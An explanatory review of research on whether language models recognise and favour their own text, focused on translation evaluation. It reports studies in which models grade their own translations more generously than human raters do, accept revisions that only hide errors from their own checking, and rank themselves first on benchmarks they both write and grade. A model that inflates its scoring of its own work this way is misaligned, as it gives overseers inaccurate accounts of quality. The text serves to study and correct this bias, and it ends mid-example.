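Compared with the professionals, GPT-5.2 marked significantly more errors in the human translations and significantly fewer in the machine ones. Gerrits and colleagues describe this as a bias in favour of machine translation. A simpler explanation also fits the totals. GPT-5.2 may mark about the same number of errors whatever it reads, which would make it seem too harsh on good translations and too lenient on bad ones.

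The particular words GPT-5.2 marked are better evidence of a bias. The professionals had praised 38 solutions, and GPT-5.2 marked 15 of them as errors, seven of them major. It also penalised correct adaptations to the reader's culture. For example, an American "second floor" is the first floor in the Netherlands, so the human translator changed it to "first floor". GPT-5.2 marked this change as an error but accepted GPT-4o's literal "second floor", which a Dutch reader would understand as one storey higher than the original meant.

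The sample is small, and the professionals who marked the errors had also written the human and edited versions. They may have shown the same bias that researchers look for in models, by being lenient towards work like their own.

*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024), an older and larger study, found a similar preference. It compared published human translations of 188 paragraphs with machine translations. When professional translators rated overall quality, they preferred the human version to those of the leading systems in 94.4% of cases. GPT-4o mini, prompted to find and classify errors, preferred the human version in at most 9.6%. But students who counted errors in much the same way preferred the human version only 42.7% of the time, compared with 82.1% when they chose the best and worst translations. Part of the problem is therefore counting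 errors, which gives a translator no credit for a good solution.

In both literary studies, the judge was not one of the models that produced the translations, so neither study directly measures self-assessment. But Zhang and colleagues found that language models translate more literally than people do, and that GPT-4o mini preferred literal translations. A judge with that preference will tend to overrate translations by language models, including its own.

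## Picking out one's own text: two experiments with opposite results

A model that overrates its own translations may not be able to recognise them. Two well-known experiments on whether models recognise their own text reached opposite conclusions. One used news summaries and the other used short essays and explanations, so neither tested translations.

### Summaries in pairs

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Each model summarised 2,000 news articles from two public collections, which also included a human-written summary of every article. The researchers standardised punctuation and capitalisation in all the summaries so that formatting would not reveal the author.

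In the pair test, a model saw two summaries of one article, its own and one by another model or a person, and had to say which it had written. It answered twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers averaged the probability it gave each summary. Order had a large effect on these models. When they instead had to choose the better summary, swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

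GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored above 50%. All three models were best at distinguishing their own summaries from human ones. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of either GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had trouble distinguishing its own from GPT-4's.

The models did worse when they saw a single summary and had to say whether they had written it. Only GPT-4 still told its own summaries from others noticeably better than chance, although it denied writing almost all of them, including its own. It could do both because the researchers scored the probability it gave to "yes" rather than its answer. As an invented example, suppose GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 15% for its own summary and 5% for Llama 2's. It would answer "no" both times, but its score would be 15 ÷ (15 + 5), or 0.75.

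Training on 500 examples raised both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90% accuracy in the pair test, and training on one collection of articles also improved recognition on the other. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Recognition and preference were also correlated at the level of individual pairs. On one collection, the correlation between GPT-3.5's confidence that a summary was its own and its preference for that summary was 0.41 (Kendall's τ) before training and 0.74 after. Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition causes the preference, but a correlation can't establish that.

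### One text and ten names

In October 2025, *Know Thyself?* reported that models consistently fail to recognise their own text. It tested ten models from eight companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, in response to 20 everyday prompts such as explaining the importance of renewable energy or describing the benefits and challenges of remote work.

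In the yes/no test, a model received one text and the question "Did you generate this text?" In the choice test, it received one text and a list of the ten models, and had to name the author.

| Result | 100-word texts | 500-word texts | Score without any recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no test, average accuracy | 82.1% | 72.3% | 90% (always "no") |
| Yes/no test, lowest and highest model | 47.9%, 90.0% | 11.4%, 90.0% | 90% (always "no") |
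| Choice among ten, accuracy | 10.3% | 10.9% | 10% |
| Guesses that named a GPT or Claude model | 94.0% | 97.7% | 40% |

The paper's results section gives 10.3% and 10.9% in the reverse order. Its introduction and significance tests support the order shown here, since 10.3% correct out of 1,000 guesses would give the p-value of 0.75 listed for the short texts. The paper also mentions 10,000 guesses per length. With that many, 10.9% would probably be statistically different from chance but still useless in practice.

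An accuracy below 90% in the yes/no test doesn't rule out recognition, so the F1 scores are better evidence. Every model scored below 30 out of 100, and answering "yes" every time would score 18. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "yes" for far more of the 500-word texts than of the 100-word ones. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes".

The choice test mostly measures how well a model identifies the other nine authors rather than itself, because only one text in ten is its own. GPT-4.1 apparently named itself every time, which gets all of its own texts right but scores only 10% overall. Five of the ten models never named themselves for the short texts, and six never did for the long ones.

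### How much easier a pair is

Some of the gap between 73.5% and 10% is arithmetic. Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, proposed a simple way to compare tests with different numbers of candidates. They assume that a model gives each text a score, with some random noise, and picks the highest. Scores for other authors' texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for its own texts have mean X instead. In a pair,

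accuracy = Φ(X ÷ √2)

where Φ(a) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a. GPT-4's 73.5% corresponds to an X of about 0.89. With ten texts to choose from, the same X gives an accuracy of about 31%.

Having more candidates would therefore lower GPT-4's score a lot, but not to 10%. The ten-way test was also harder because it gave the model ten names and only one text, so the model could compare the text only with what it had learned in training about how each system writes.

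St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, tested the same models in different formats to measure the effect of format. They used 21 models and 250 prompts for summaries, conversation, answers to safety questions, and code. A model saw either one text or a pair, presented either inside the user's message or as if the model had written them as earlier replies. For single texts, the researchers told the model that half were its own, and they weighted its own texts and the others equally, so chance was 50%.

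The table shows a model's estimated accuracy against a rival of equal quality. Quality is measured by users' votes on Arena, a public leaderboard. The averages in the last row cover more models than the rows above.

| Model | Pair, in user's message | Single text, in user's message | Pair, as earlier replies | Single text, as earlier reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72.2% | 61.5% | 79.2% | 54.4% |
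| Qwen 3.0 80B | 78.4% | 51.4% | 71.9% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.2% | 52.6% | 69.1% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 60.1% | 52.4% | 49.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 44.0% | 45.9% | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 59.9% | 54.0% | 59.8% | 51.6% |

Most models recognised their own text better in pairs, as Panickssery and colleagues found. With single texts, as in *Know Thyself?*, they were close to chance. Qwen 3.0 80B would look like a clear success when tested with pairs and a failure when tested with single texts. GPT-4.1, however, did better with single texts than with pairs when both appeared in the user's message.

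### Claiming the best text

A model can do well in a pair test just by choosing the better text. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern with a test based on banks' security questions. They asked ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, to invent questions whose answers would reveal which model had given them. One question was to name any entity and three of its unique attributes. All ten models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each model then had to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

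Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time, well below chance. The models largely agreed on whose answers to pick, and the resulting order resembled a public ranking of general ability. The pattern hardly changed when the researchers asked which answer a model preferred instead of which it had written. The models were also no better at recognising their own answers to questions they had invented.

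Some of the successes came from obvious habits. Llama 3 70B often began by complimenting the user or expressing excitement. It picked out its own answers 80% of the time when they had such an opening, and 67% of the time when they had neither such an opening nor a refusal. For Claude 3 Opus, the figures were 82% and 62%. Translations would not normally contain this clue, because the tester would remove everything except the translated text.

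St. Amand and colleagues found the same reliance on quality in newer models. When the user's message contained both texts, recognition rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the model outscored its rival on Arena. A model at the table's average would pick its own text about 75% of the time against a rival 100 points weaker, and about 45% of the time against one 100 points stronger. But most models still beat chance against rivals with equal scores, so quality as Arena measures it doesn't fully explain recognition. The researchers did not control for length or correctness, and the user votes behind Arena scores may not match a model's own preferences.

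The same problem could account for some of GPT-4's 73.5%. In a comparison by Panickssery and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. If GPT-4 had always picked the summary people preferred as its own, it would have scored about 60% against these two models. GPT-4 preferred its own summaries much more strongly than people preferred them, so it could have scored higher by picking whichever summary it preferred itself.

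### Beliefs about who writes well

In the ten-way test, assumptions about which models write well made most of the models worse at recognising their own text. The four that gave written reasoning often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the leading families and attributed good writing to them. A Qwen or Kimi model that writes a good essay will then name another model as its author.

Some models were also wrong about their own identity. When asked who it was, GLM-4.5 answered "Claude" half the time, while the other nine models always named the right family. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning was that "gpt-5" on the list couldn't be real because OpenAI had not released it yet, which was presumably true when OpenAI collected the training data. In another case, GPT-5 attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because of the pattern "not merely X but Y", although Gemini used "not merely" more than any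 other model in the longer texts.

Caution also biases the answers in yes/no tests. In one answer, GPT-5 leaned towards "no" because "claiming authorship without certainty isn't a good idea". That is sensible when most texts come from elsewhere, but it makes the answers a poor measure of how well the model can distinguish its own text from others. Bai and colleagues also suggest that companies may have trained their models to avoid claiming authorship so that they don't seem self-conscious. Telling the models that one of the ten had written each text hardly improved the results.

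### Clues that models don't use

Texts contain plenty of evidence of which model wrote them. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate classifier trained on many outputs from several models. It identified the model that wrote each text with very high accuracy, and shuffling the words in each text barely reduced that accuracy. Much of the evidence must therefore be in the choice of words.

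Some of that evidence also reaches the numbers inside the model that has to answer. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Surgery*, worked with three open models of about 8 billion parameters each. They recorded h, the list of numbers in a model's last layer after it had read a text, for sets of its own texts and of another author's. From each set they extracted the directions V in which these lists were strongest. For a new text, they compared

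‖V_selfᵀh‖ with ‖V_otherᵀh‖

and attributed the text to whichever author gave the larger value. They then adjusted h so that the model would give the matching answer. Average accuracy on single texts rose from 39% to 83% for Qwen, from 49% to 66% for Llama and from 49% to 88% for a DeepSeek model.

The decision comes from comparing the two values, using labelled examples, and the adjustment then makes the model repeat that decision. The experiment shows that the model contains the evidence, but not that the model could use it unaided. Zhou and colleagues describe this as awakening a hidden awareness, which is a stronger claim than the method supports. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) also trained a classifier on internal numbers, to separate models' own news summaries from human ones, and found usable evidence in nearly every layer.

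Models react to their own text even when they aren't asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five open models read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts. Every model had lower entropy (it was more certain of the next token) when reading its own answers than when reading the other models' answers. The effect was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (about 0.14 to 0.58 bits) in those with about 70 billion. It was also absent in the version of Llama that had not had chat training.

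This reaction needn't help the model answer a question about authorship, because that answer seems to depend on a different process.

### Words inserted into a model's own turn

Evidence for the different process comes from experiments in which researchers inserted words into a model's reply. Many systems let a user write the beginning of the reply, and the model continues as if it had written those words.

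Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then replaced the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. But when he also added the pattern of internal numbers that represents bread to the model's processing of the original sentence, before the reply, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 often accepted the word as intentional and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the reply did not have a similar effect. The models were apparently checking the word against an earlier record of what they had been about to say.

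G. and Lindsey found a similar check in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food, inserted "Haggis is" at the start of its reply, and then asked whether someone had inserted the opening. In the five subject areas where the model reliably detected short insertions, it put the probability of an insertion at 0.56 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the stored numbers for the question with those for a question about haggis. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the other. Changing only the part of these numbers related to surprise and entropy made no difference, so the model's report doesn't rely on the reaction that lowers entropy.

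These abilities apply to a conversation still in the model's context. They might let a model notice that someone had changed a word in a translation it had just produced, but they wouldn't help it recognise the translation in a fresh session. Lindsey stresses that the introspective abilities he found are highly unreliable.

### Models released in 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and the newest ones are much better at a related task. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models one text at a time and asked which model had written it, without a list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The prompt asked for a name, quoted evidence and reasoning.

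| Model making the guess | Right company, texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Right company, texts from the other eight | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

This is much higher than the 10% in *Know Thyself?*, but the two tests differ. Naming a company is easier than naming a version, and nobody asked these models to claim a text as their own. Still, better models probably account for much of the improvement. In a related test, Desai and colleagues had models judge whether a person or an AI had written a text's prose. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 75% for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

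Exact versions remain difficult to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half the texts by three models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts by the 24 models released in 2026. This is because its training data would have contained many examples from the older models and few or none from the newer ones. A new model has the same problem with its own writing, because almost none of it existed when the company collected the training data. It may recognise the style of its family but attribute the text to an older model in that family.

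Similarities between models can also lead to misattribution. The three best models attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues point to reports that both companies trained models on Claude's outputs. A Claude model asked to pick out its own text might therefore also pick texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

Claude Opus 5.5 identified AI texts from three companies almost perfectly, so it could have recognised Claude's texts using the same general knowledge of how AI systems write, without any special access to itself.

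### What a translation leaves to recognise

None of these recognition experiments used translations, and scores would probably have been lower if they had. In *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, a model continues a passage from its first 128 characters, and the test pairs its continuation with the original human one. The model can take the passage in almost any direction, whereas a translator has to keep the events, arguments and examples of the source.

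Many of the clues that Desai and colleagues list would disappear in a faithful translation, because the source determines what the text says. For example, when writing news articles, GPT models point out gaps in the evidence, while Gemini invents named sources and quotations. Claude's opinion pieces treat the other side charitably. Small habits could survive translation, such as Claude's spaces around dashes or Gemini's mixture of curly and straight quotation marks, but a tester could easily remove these, as Panickssery and colleagues did with punctuation.

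A translator still has to choose between acceptable wordings, but it takes many such choices to identify an author. Suppose that at each choice a model independently picks wording A 60% of the time and its rival picks it 40% of the time. The model labels a text as its own if most of the choices in it are A. It would be right about 98% of the time with 101 choices, 85% with 25, and only 68% with five. An essay might contain hundreds of choices in content and wording, but a translated sentence may contain only a few in which two good systems differ.

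The closest evidence comes from classical Chinese poetry, whose strict forms also limit a writer's choices. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), models had to detect poems written by AI. ByteDance's Doubao Seed-1.6 detected 37% of GPT-4.1's poems but only 16% of its own. GPT-4.1 detected less than 7% of each model's poems. Most models were little or no better at detecting their own poems than those of other models.

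Different systems can also produce very similar wording. In Xu and colleagues' self-bias experiments, Claude's outputs shared about as many character sequences with those of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as with one another. If two translations are nearly identical, even a perfect judge of style would have no basis for telling them apart.

Translation leaves distinctive traces in a text, but they may not identify the translator. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) used a classifier trained to detect translated text, but not on any machine translations. It still labelled 90% of the machine translations as translated, so people and machines must leave some of the same traces. Those shared traces can't help a model pick out its own translation from two versions of the same sentence. According to *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*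 (2026), earlier classifiers could often tell machine translations from human ones, especially in longer texts, but had difficulty with translations from systems they had not been trained on.

Research is mixed on whether a model's style carries over from one language to another. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites work in which a text's origin could still be identified after paraphrasing or translation. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) cites more recent results in which attribution did not always transfer between languages. A model that can recognise its own English text may therefore not recognise its own text in Czech or Hausa.

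A translation test would give the model the advantage of having the source sentence. It could work out how it would translate that sentence and look for the closest match. This would work best where systems translate differently, which is more likely in languages with less written text. Xu and colleagues concentrated on such languages because models make distinct errors in them, whereas they translate almost perfectly between major languages. A model might then recognise its own translation by a mistake it would make again, without identifying it as a mistake.

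## Three models that each rank themselves first at translation

A model that misses a mistake when grading a translation will probably leave it in when revising. In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models repeatedly revise their own translations. The models graded their translations more and more generously, even though the translations weren't getting better.

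### Ten rounds of revision

The models, which included GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, translated 100 texts into English from each of four languages: Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian. Each model then listed the errors in its translation and scored it using the usual MQM weights, with a minimum of −25. It used this list to revise the translation, and the new version replaced the previous one only if the model gave it a higher score.

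Bias in this study is the model's score minus the true score, averaged over the texts, so a positive number means that the model overrates itself. For most texts, the researchers estimated the true score with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. For Yoruba, a graduate student also marked the errors in a sample of 50 texts for three of the models:

| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds |
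|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

According to the student's marks, none of the three had measurably improved its translations, although an automatic measure of fluency did rise.

One Yoruba sentence is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4 first translated this as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the human rater scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, the translation said "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes", and GPT-4 had changed "he added" to "he elaborated". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave its translation a perfect 0.

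The rule for accepting revisions helps to explain this, because a revision can earn a higher score by correcting an error or by rewording it so that the model no longer notices it, and the rule accepts both. Choosing the best of many drafts has the same effect. When a small Llama 2 model picked the one it rated best from 32 drafts, its bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 for a single draft.

The models also seemed to give higher scores to text in their own style. Xu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini reword 100 translations by another system without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the originals too low. After the rewording, all three models' bias rose, mainly because the quality had fallen but the models gave the new versions higher scores.

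With outside help, GPT-4 could correct the sentence about the mice. A separate program with access to the reference translation gave it each error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. After two revisions GPT-4 had the age and the animal right, and the human score was −1. So GPT-4 could read the Yoruba better than its own checking suggested.

These are old models, and one person did the rating. Larger versions of Llama 2 were also less biased than smaller ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

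### Writing the test as well as grading it

Good test sets are expensive, especially for languages with few professional translators, so some developers have a model write the texts to translate and then grade the translations. *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a later study also led by Wenda Xu, tested whether this favours the model that writes the texts and grades the translations. Zouhar and colleagues adapted the study's self-bias formula for the Last Translation Benchmark.

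They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The main experiments covered translation into English from Bemba (spoken in Zambia), Aymara (Bolivia and Peru), Luo (Kenya and Tanzania) and Kurdish, with 200 texts for each language. All three models translated every text, in three set-ups:

| Set-up | Author of the source texts | Grader of the translations |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | The model | MetricX-24, without a reference |
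| Grading only | People (the FLORES-200 collection) | The model |
| Both | The model | The model |

When writing a test, the model received a random topic, style and length for each text, for example a short, humorous piece on space exploration. By default it also wrote a reference translation of each text, which the graders did not receive. When grading, the model scored one translation at a time from 1 (inadequate) to 6 (outstanding). The researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks and averaged the ranks.

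The self-bias score is

self-bias = rank the model gives itself − average rank the other two models give it

A negative score therefore means that the model favours itself, which is the opposite of the convention in the Last Translation Benchmark. In the set-up where a model does both jobs, each model's rankings come from texts that it wrote, so Claude's rank for itself and Gemini's rank for Claude are based on different texts.

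Here are the average ranks for that set-up over the four languages, partly worked back from the published bias scores:

| Translations by | Gemini's test and grades | GPT-4.1's test and grades | Claude's test and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.22** | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | **1.22** | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | **1.12** |

Every model comes first on its own test. With one more decimal place, the self-bias scores are

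Claude: 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = 1.123 − 1.673 = −0.550

GPT-4.1: 1.222 − 1.516 = −0.294

Gemini: 1.222 − 1.483 = −0.261

Claude ranks first of the three translators on its own test and last on each of the other two models' tests. On Bemba, Gemini's average rank for itself was 1.00, so its own translation got the highest score, or tied for it, on practically every text.

### Which job causes the bias

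The models favoured themselves in all three set-ups:

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias add up and that combining them makes the problem worse. All three models were more biased when they both wrote and graded the test than when they only wrote it. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only graded than when they did both. If the two sources added up, GPT-4.1's score for doing both would be −0.682, more than twice the actual figure.

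The grading-only texts came from a different collection, so the comparison isn't exact. Only Claude's results clearly fit the idea that writing and grading reinforce each other. But each can produce bias on its own, and grading seems to contribute more.

### Why writing the test could help

A model that has to supply a translation with each text may avoid anything it can't translate. To test this, the researchers had the models write Bemba and Aymara texts without reference translations, then compared the MetricX scores, where numbers closer to zero are better. For Bemba, Gemini scored −8.49 without references and −2.73 with them, so the texts with references were apparently much easier. Claude's scores differed much less, at −4.07 without references and −3.89 with them.

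But avoidance can't be the main cause of the self-bias, because the bias didn't shrink when the models no longer had to supply references. Averaged over the three models and both languages, it was −0.42 with references and −0.44 without.

Another possible cause is repetition. A model with a limited command of Bemba may fall back on the same phrases whatever the topic, and those may be phrases it handles well. The researchers compared each text with the model's other texts and with each rival's texts, using chrF, which counts shared character sequences. They averaged the five highest matches in each case. The table gives the number of points by which a model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled the rivals' texts:

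| Model | Bemba and Aymara texts | English texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.8 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

All three models repeated themselves more in Bemba and Aymara than in English. But Claude had the strongest self-bias when it did both jobs, even though its texts were the least distinctive by this measure.

The researchers also measured vocabulary with the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. They expressed the gap between two models' average ratios in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). In English, the gaps were negligible, between 0.08 and 0.19. In Bemba and Aymara, they were between 0.66 and 1.49, and the largest was between Gemini and Claude.

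Much of that gap probably comes from texts in which Gemini got stuck repeating itself. One Aymara text about mobile phones ends with the word *lurawinak* ("activities") repeated dozens of times. Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities", repairing its own mistake. About 22% of Gemini's Bemba and Aymara texts broke down this way, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

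Xu, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a model copes better with its own degenerate texts than its rivals do. The published percentages imply that Gemini repaired 12 of its own 89 degenerate texts, while GPT-4.1 repaired eight of them and Claude five. But an advantage of at most seven texts out of 400 can't account for much of Gemini's bias. GPT-4.1 repaired four of its own 23 degenerate texts, no more of them than Gemini did, and Claude had no degenerate texts, so it could not have benefited in this way.

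### Choosing more varied texts

If repetition causes bias, more varied tests should reduce it. The researchers had each model write four times as many Bemba and Aymara texts as they needed. From these they selected the most repetitive, the most varied and a random set:

| Set-up and selection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only, most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
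| Writing only, random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Writing only, most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |
| Both jobs, most repetitive | −0.400 | −0.280 | −0.685 |
| Both jobs, random | −0.342 | −0.256 | −0.616 |
| Both jobs, most varied | −0.250 | −0.265 | −0.600 |

This is the best evidence that repetition matters, because the researchers changed it deliberately. With MetricX as the grader, every model showed significantly less bias on the varied texts than on the repetitive ones. Claude's improvement was the largest in the paper's figures, at 0.25, although the paper describes it as more modest than the others'.

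Random selection is the more practical comparison because someone who wants a fairer test would otherwise use an ordinary set of texts. Although varied texts can't correct a grader's bias toward its own translations, choosing them instead of random ones helped Gemini noticeably, barely helped Claude and didn't help GPT-4.1 when the models did both jobs.

### Where the bias is small

The bias nearly disappeared when the models translated in the opposite direction. When they wrote English texts, translated them into Bemba or Aymara and graded the results, the scores ranged from −0.15 to 0.14. The researchers think this is because all three models write varied English, so none of them produces a test with peculiarities that suit it as a translator.

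That can't be the whole explanation, because the grading-only results followed the same pattern with texts written by people. Those scores were between −0.11 and 0.10 out of English, but between −0.30 and −0.44 into English. Repeated misreadings may play a part. If a model misreads a Bemba word when translating and again when grading, it will mark down a rival's correct translation. A model is much less likely to misread an English source. The study didn't test this.

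Gemini's result for Kurdish is the one exception among the scores into English. Its self-bias was only 0.005, because the other two models disagreed with its ranking in opposite directions and by similar amounts. Claude ranked Gemini's translations from Kurdish about 0.15 higher than Gemini did, and GPT-4.1 ranked them about 0.14 lower.

For Chinese to English, each model still gave itself the highest score, but the gaps were tiny. Gemini gave itself 6.000 out of 6 and both rivals 5.998. The widest gap was on Claude's test, where Claude's translations averaged 5.633 and GPT-4.1's 5.542. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a preference to show, so they don't prove that the models would be fair on harder Chinese texts.

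The researchers also checked a task other than translation, based on Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots' answers. Here the models wrote the questions, answered them and graded the answers, without any human votes:

| Language of the questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

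Xu, Agrawal and colleagues say that self-bias is near zero in languages with plenty of text and rises sharply in the others. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 favoured itself by about 0.2 in all three languages, so a limited command of the language can't explain its bias.

Tests written and graded by a model can still be useful for comparing other systems. All three models ranked the Bemba translations by three open models in the same order: Gemma 3, Mistral Large, then Qwen 3. Gemini showed no favouritism towards Gemma, although Google makes both.

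### Other models as the measure of truth

The self-bias formula treats the average rank given by two rival models as the true rank. The rivals may be wrong, and each also has its own translation in the contest. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that human rankings would be a better standard, but argue that these are hardest to get in the languages where developers most need automatic tests.

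Ties make the problem worse. Without ties, the three ranks for a text add up to 6 (1 + 2 + 3), but the columns in the table of average ranks add up to only about 4.1 to 4.5. The graders must often have given two or three translations the same score, and tied translations must have shared the better rank.

Suppose three models translate equally well. Model A gives itself 5 and the others 4, while B and C give everyone 5. A then ranks the three models 1, 2 and 2, and B and C rank all of them 1. Only A is a biased grader, but its self-bias is 1 − 1 = 0, while B's is 1 − (2 + 1) ÷ 2 = −0.5 even though B gave every model the same score.

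Comparing each rank with the average rank on the same test reduces this distortion. The recalculated scores for doing both jobs are about −0.26 for Gemini, −0.40 for GPT-4.1 and −0.44 for Claude. All three models still favour themselves, but Claude no longer stands out.

In the writing-only set-up, MetricX does the grading instead of biased rivals, but it may not be reliable in these languages. The organisers of the 2025 WMT competition left MetricX and their other main metrics out of the rankings for Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages in their test with the least written text, because nobody had shown that the metrics work for them.

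### What human raters thought of the three models

Each model's test is more informative about the other two models than about itself. GPT-4.1's test put Gemini ahead of Claude, Claude's put Gemini ahead of GPT-4.1, and Gemini's put GPT-4.1 narrowly ahead of Claude. Together, these rankings give the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude.

Human raters mostly agreed with that order in the official WMT results, which Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than both "Claude-4" and GPT-4.1 in 13 of the 16 language pairs, and higher than Claude in another pair where people didn't rate GPT-4.1. The full order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third, held in 11 pairs. Claude scored highest of the three only from English to Chinese.

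This supports using the rivals' ranks as a rough guide, and it makes Claude's first place on its own test look doubtful. Gemini's first place on its own test may be correct, even if the test exaggerated its lead. But the competition included none of the four languages in the self-bias study and no translation into English, and its organisers don't specify which Claude 4 model they used. Human ratings are also less reliable when a language has few trained raters. For Maasai, the professional human translation scored only 9.6 out of 100, and the correlation between raters' scores was 0.17.

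The same competition offers a counter-example to self-bias. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 as one of its automatic judges. From English to Czech, GPT-4.1 gave Gemini's translations 91.5 and its own 89.7. Cohere's Command A, which was judging two other companies' models, put GPT-4.1 slightly ahead, at 84.2 to 83.8. From English to Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1 again placed Gemini just ahead of itself, while human raters scored GPT-4.1 much higher than Gemini, at 77.0 to 60.6. Both examples are translations out of English, where the self-bias study also found little or no favouritism.

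*FiRE* (2026) includes the human comparison that the self-bias study lacks. It compares how often a judge prefers translations from its own model series with how often other judges and human annotators prefer those translations. It suggests that self-preference may arise because models see a lot of their own text late in training and so come to favour translations that match their own probabilities.

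Newer models may behave differently. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored its own translations about the same as Grok 4.3 did, and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro did. It scored translations by two weaker models 10 to 22 points lower than those two judges did. Gemini wasn't simply favouring its own family, because one of the weaker models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, though the gap between its scores for its own translations and the weaker ones could look like favouritism if viewed alone. In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge in its main test ranked its own answers more favourably than outside judges did.

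## Separating favouritism from real quality

A judge that prefers its own output may be right. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself first on its own translation test, and human raters in a separate competition mostly placed it ahead of the same two rivals. To show that a judge favours itself, researchers have to know how often its output was actually better.

Suppose four judges each compare 100 of their own outputs with a rival's, and each picks its own 80 times (the numbers are invented):

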